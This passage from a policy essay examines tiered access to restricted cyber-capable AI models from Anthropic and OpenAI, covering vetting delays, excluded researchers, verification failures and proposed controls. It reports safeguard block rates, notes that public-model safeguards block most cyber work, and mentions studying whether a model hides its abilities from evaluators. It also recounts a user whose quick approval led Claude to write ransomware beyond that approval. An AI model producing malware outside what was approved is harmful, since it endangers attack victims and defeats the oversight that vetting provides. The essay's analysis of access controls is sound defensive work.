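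The information a lab normally collects would not have been enough to identify the people the order covered. The order depended on nationality, so it covered a French engineer in New York but not an American in Paris. An IP address can suggest where someone is, but not their nationality, and a company's registration number doesn't show the nationality of its staff. A passport does, but many people prove their identity with a driving licence, which often doesn't. Even a lab that had seen every passport might have recorded only that the check succeeded, not the person's nationality.

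The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Collecting users' nationalities would be hard to justify for Fable. Anthropic said the recalled model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a nationality database of that size would create a large, permanent privacy risk to guard against a rare kind of order.

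The case is stronger for Mythos, which has far fewer users, all of whom have already accepted some vetting. But the lab doesn't need copies of their passports. Each customer could keep the documents it already holds as an employer and prepare a yes-or-no answer for each named user, to send only if an order requires it. The lab could then maintain access for users with a "yes" and suspend it for everyone else, including anyone without an answer. It would have to test this with customers beforehand and ask its lawyers whether a regulator would accept the customers' word.

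This arrangement still has drawbacks. A list of foreign nationals who do security work at banks and power companies would interest a hostile intelligence service, and employers might avoid hiring people who could lose access. Having this information ready would also make it easier for a government to demand exclusions by nationality, because the lab could no longer say that complying would require shutting off access for everyone.

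A lab should therefore decide before the next order which facts about users it could need, who will hold them and when to delete them. Employer, work location and approved project are useful for ordinary access decisions even without such an order. Preparing to check nationality is worthwhile only if a partial shutdown would protect something important, such as the defence of a power grid. A lab that decides not to prepare for this should warn customers that a similar order could force it to switch the model off for all of them, so that they can test a replacement in advance.

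## What tighter controls cost researchers and partners

Government orders that take a model away from everyone are rare. Honest users are more likely to lose time because a review is slow, their work fits none of the lab's categories, or the lab blocks them by mistake.

### Waiting for approval

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews currently take longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target, and OpenAI gives none for Daybreak. It says only that the identity check may be quick and that the timing depends on the rest of its review.

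A two-week wait is a nuisance for planned work, but it may be too long in an emergency. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research on flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the public learned of them. These flaws stay unpatched for a median of nine days after the attack is detected. A company that applies for Defense Access on the day of detection should have the model with about a week of that period left. If it needs Red Team Access, the nine days will be over before Anthropic's target date.

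Anthropic makes the wait for approval less disruptive by giving applicants for a higher tier access to the lower one in the meantime, if they qualify for it. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, which are much of what a company needs in the first days of an attack.

Defensive access is a poor substitute for red-team access in offensive work. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage attacks. Defense safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while Red Team safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, barely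 more than the 1.5% it completed with no approval.

Security teams should therefore apply before they need access. A company that needs access and doesn't have it can hire a security firm already approved for client work. Anthropic approves each service a firm offers and doesn't appear to require a new approval for each client.

Waiting for approval allows time for scrutiny, but early applicants didn't always get much of it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request to look for patterns in the settings of Git, a common programming tool. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was accepted a few days later. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him, which his approval didn't cover, and he concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". A post on the security site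 AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block in the morning and approval that afternoon. Reviews that fast delay honest users very little, and probably don't hinder dishonest ones much more. A two-week check of a firm's team and references is easier to justify, especially for a tier that blocked nothing in Anthropic's test.

### People the categories leave out

People who can't get access to a restricted model have to use the public models, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models' safeguards block most cyber work.

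Neither lab admits individuals to its upper tiers. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living would have to set up a company first. Under Anthropic's rules, a one-person firm with a recent CVE credit in its own name could then apply for Red Team Access. Presumably the labs want an employer who can watch the user and answer for them, but in a one-person firm the employer and the user are the same person. It would make more sense to admit a few individuals with long public records and monitor them more closely than to make them register a company.

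Small testing firms can also be limited to Defense Access. A firm with no CVE credit, accreditation or similar standing needs two certified testers to go further, so a firm of three self-taught testers with a dozen satisfied clients would not qualify. Instead of the certificates, Anthropic could accept references from several clients and phone them. A client that has let the testers attack its network and would hire them again is better evidence of honest conduct than an exam result.

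Beginners also have trouble qualifying. AppSec Santa guessed from the first approvals that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organization, such as conference talks and CVE credits. Todd describes the individuals eligible for Defense Access as researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, which someone in their first year won't have. OpenAI also refuses anyone under 18.

Location can rule people out whatever their record. OpenAI can't approve applicants in regions where its Daybreak program is unavailable. Anthropic's terms exclude companies that are based in China or Russia, or majority-owned from either country, according to Mosk. There is a reason for the rule, since a lab has little chance of holding someone responsible in a country where it doesn't operate. But one of the excluded companies is Lenovo, and an unfixed flaw in its software can harm laptop owners in the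 United States.

Some researchers want to study Mythos itself rather than use it for security work. They might test whether it hides its abilities from evaluators, or measure how often its safeguards fail. All three of Anthropic's tiers describe security work, so these researchers have no obvious place to apply.

Outside evaluators struggled to get enough access even before the restricted models arrived. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access depends on the developer's discretion, and that evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch. The labs have some reason for caution, because the April incident reportedly began with a contractor who evaluated models. But a lab that chooses its own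 evaluators can also exclude those likely to criticize its models.

In June, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to give priority to safety testers, among others, in later expansions, but the description of its October tiers doesn't mention them. Both labs should give researchers a way to study the models. Access should cover named models, end on a fixed date and run on a machine that the lab or a university controls. The lab could ask researchers to delay publishing a dangerous finding while it fixes the problem, but it shouldn't be able to stop publication.

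Mosk studied one large group of outsiders, the people who search other companies' software for flaws and often sell what they find to the vendor. About 7,200 such people and teams received credit for finding at least one flaw in 2024. After Glasswing began, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to stay active, so exclusion moved them to other software rather than driving them out. Some may have earned less, though, because smaller vendors may pay little or nothing for a report.

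### Refusals and removals by mistake

On 19 August 2026, people with Daybreak Blue began reporting that their access had vanished without warning. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again. Several then reported that the new check rejected them, and that after three attempts it wouldn't start. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), support told the original poster, who had held access for more than a month, to reapply. The system then marked the user ineligible, and support said it couldn't restore the earlier approval.

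OpenAI has since apologized and called the problem its own error, but it has not made clear what the error was. It says it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, which could mean that the fault had let some people in without a proper check. If so, OpenAI was right to check them again. The forum posts also can't be confirmed, and they overrepresent people who had trouble, because those who regained access easily had no reason to post. But even if every original approval was unsound, OpenAI should have warned people and made sure the new check worked before sending them to it.

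An earlier case looks more like an ordinary fault. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI kept refusing them even after Persona confirmed their identity. A colleague on the same team succeeded after a few tries on different devices. OpenAI staff replied that the program allowed no retries or appeals.

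The current rules are only slightly more lenient. An applicant may try again if OpenAI's system offers another attempt, but support can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days. That seems fair, since Anthropic wrote in an earlier help page for the program, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly".

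An individual Daybreak member who loses every sign-in method has to wait at least 48 hours to recover the account with a saved recovery key. Without a key, the member may lose the account permanently, and support can't bypass the rule.

This is harsh but worth keeping. If support staff could reset an account, an attacker would only have to fool one of them. The 48-hour wait gives the real owner time to notice that someone else has started a recovery. A member can avoid most of the risk of being locked out by registering a second hardware key and keeping it in a different building.

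The same reasoning doesn't justify refusing to hear appeals about eligibility. Someone who appeals a refusal still has to satisfy a reviewer, so an appeal doesn't give an attacker access to anyone's account. OpenAI can keep its fraud checks secret and still tell an honest applicant that a photo was unreadable or that an old application is blocking the new one. It should give every refused applicant one review by a person, with a deadline. When OpenAI is at fault, it should also leave access on for a few days while people verify again, unless it has a specific reason to suspect an account.

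### How many defenders to admit

In April the labs disagreed about how many defenders should get access. Anthropic chose about 50 organizations, while OpenAI planned for thousands of people. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios.

That was easier for OpenAI to say because it was probably sharing a less dangerous tool. Mosk cites ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop working exploits. In the US government's evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after announcing its plan, scored 40.7.

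The most awkward omission from Anthropic's list was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA was left out even though the National Security Agency was already using the model. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA didn't get full access until early June, and that the White House still hadn't told it clearly how to use the model.

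Anthropic may not have been to blame. The company had briefed CISA on the model, and the agency had lost more than a third of its staff. OpenAI wasn't offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to American agencies on launch day either. But the episode shows that a hand-picked list can leave out one of the most obvious candidates for two months.

**The case for starting small** is that a few companies' software runs nearly everywhere. When Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If such a company fixes its code, all its users benefit, including those who will never have access to Mythos. Anthropic also said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Until such safeguards exist, each additional user adds risk that only vetting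 can reduce.

Mosk's results offer some support for this. He compared 13 Glasswing participants with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get the model. Relative to those firms, the participants' disclosures of flaws more than doubled, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

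The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6%, but users have suffered just as many attacks. The study is good evidence that publishing so many extra flaws didn't help attackers, but much weaker evidence that attacks fell.

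It also can't show how many defenders to admit, because it compares firms that had the model with firms that didn't. If access helped these 13 firms, it might well have helped a thousand more.

The case for wider access starts with the lab's control over who gets the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that closed access makes defense depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so Anthropic's choice also gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. Even a lab that chooses in good faith can decide, without answering to anyone outside, who gets to defend themselves properly.

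*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders will need the same abilities that justify restricting a model, and will need independent control over them. The June shutdown gave other countries a concrete reason to want that control.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the broadest objection to restricting access. It argues that doing so concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, improves safety only briefly, and distracts from patching and other lasting defenses. It cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. By that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

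The two sides disagree mainly about how long the access list can stay small. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. Anthropic itself expected many competitors to match Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Restricting access for a few weeks seems easy to defend, given what Mythos could do, but keeping ordinary defenders out for much longer would have been hard to justify, because attackers were going to get similar models anyway.

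Both labs moved toward a middle position, and each now has a broad lower tier and a narrow upper one, which is probably the right structure. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries and reportedly included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals in October. By then, OpenAI had required further approvals for access to its strongest cyber models.

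The early choices still matter. Todd reports that existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, while newcomers join a queue with no target date. Both labs could answer much of the kingmaker complaint by publishing how many applicants they refuse and why, and by letting outsiders review disputed refusals for the upper tiers.

Wider access also does less good if nobody has time to fix the flaws that users find. By one outside researcher's count, which Todd cites, Anthropic had marked only 202 of its 26,153 reported findings as fixed. Some other fixes may not be in the public record yet, but volunteers with a backlog of bug reports may need help with patches more than another way to find flaws. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it pays in Claude credits, which volunteers can't use for living expenses.

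### Proportionate controls for three kinds of user

The table gives reasoned recommendations. Neither lab has adopted them as a set, and nobody has tested them.

| User | Relax | Compensate with | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone open-source maintainer | Managed laptop, approved network, background check | Scans that return only results, and a check that the maintainer controls the project | ID check, hardware key with a spare, request records |
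| University group with visiting students | Managed laptops and background checks for visitors | A remote desktop run by the university, a named supervisor, an automatic end date | A separate sign-in for each person, and no visitors in the upper tiers |
| Bank's red team with outside testers | Bank-managed laptops and a second round of vetting for the testers | The testing firm's own approval, a written list of targets, an end date | Every Red Team requirement, and separate workspaces for bank and firm |

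Suppose Carla, alone and unpaid, maintains a free library for reading image files, and thousands of apps use it. She may not need direct access to a restricted model. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models for free. If Carla only wants to know about the flaws in her code, the scans give her most of the benefit of direct access with very little risk to anyone else.

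If she wants to investigate the findings herself, she should get Defense Access. The lab shouldn't require a company-managed laptop or an approved office network, because she has neither a company nor an office. It can instead confirm that she controls the library's code repository, and look more closely at her account if her requests repeatedly involve other people's servers. She should still have to prove her identity and sign in with a hardware key, because her account would be useful to a thief whether or not she works for anyone.

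Money may be a bigger obstacle for Carla than security. On Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Mythos works only with usage credits, which cost extra. Defense Access may also block her if proving a flaw takes a full exploit. An open-source foundation can apply for Red Team Access as a nonprofit, so it makes sense for one to do this testing for many maintainers like her, once Anthropic confirms that the foundation's approval covers their projects.

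A university's own approval may take longer than the AI lab's. Suppose a professor has four permanent researchers and three students who visit for ten weeks to look for flaws in hospital equipment. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes asking her university whether supervised students could use a 25-seat workspace for ordinary AI models that her group had won. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, but the same delay would take up about a quarter of the students' visit. Lavinda also examined ten academic access programs, and in eight or nine of them the public terms didn't establish that researchers could start work without further action by their institution. The professor should therefore get the university's permission before the students arrive.

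If the group uses Anthropic's Team plan, the professor should apply from a developer platform account instead, so that only this project's members get the restricted model.

The three visiting students don't need background checks, which Defense Access doesn't require. Results for someone who has just arrived from abroad may come late and cover only one country. A remote desktop run by the university is more useful. The students' access to it should end on their last day, even if the paper isn't finished, because a student may be flying home to a region the lab doesn't support. Each student needs a separate sign-in. If a project needs an exploit, a permanent researcher with Red Team Access can write it.

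The bank needs the strictest controls, and its main problem is timing. Suppose the bank's own red team of eight already has Red Team Access, and the bank hires a firm of 12, which has no approval yet, for a test that starts on 1 March. The firm must first get Red Team Access, which currently takes at least two weeks. Only then can it apply to serve clients, which takes about another week. The firm would have to apply for Red Team Access by 8 February even if everything went to plan, and early January would be safer.

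The 12 testers aren't on the team named in the bank's application, so the bank can't save time by adding them to its own workspace, even though the total of 20 people would be well under the limit of 75.

Once the firm has its own approval, the bank can loosen some of its controls. The firm's testers already have to use devices the firm controls, so giving each of them a second laptop from the bank adds cost but little safety. The bank can also rely on the firm's background checks instead of repeating them. In exchange, it should give the firm a written list of the systems the testers may attack and set a date when the permission ends. Phishing-resistant sign-in and the ban on API keys should stay unchanged, because the model will write working exploits for these testers.

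The bank should also ask for records of who tested which system and when. It can't ask for the model's answers, because Anthropic's rules for client work don't allow the client to see the model's raw output.

If the firm's approval is late, the bank doesn't have to postpone. Its own eight people can do the parts that need the model, since the systems belong to the bank, while the outside testers start with their ordinary tools. The bank's people shouldn't pass the outside testers' requests to the model, though, because that would give the firm the access it is still waiting for.
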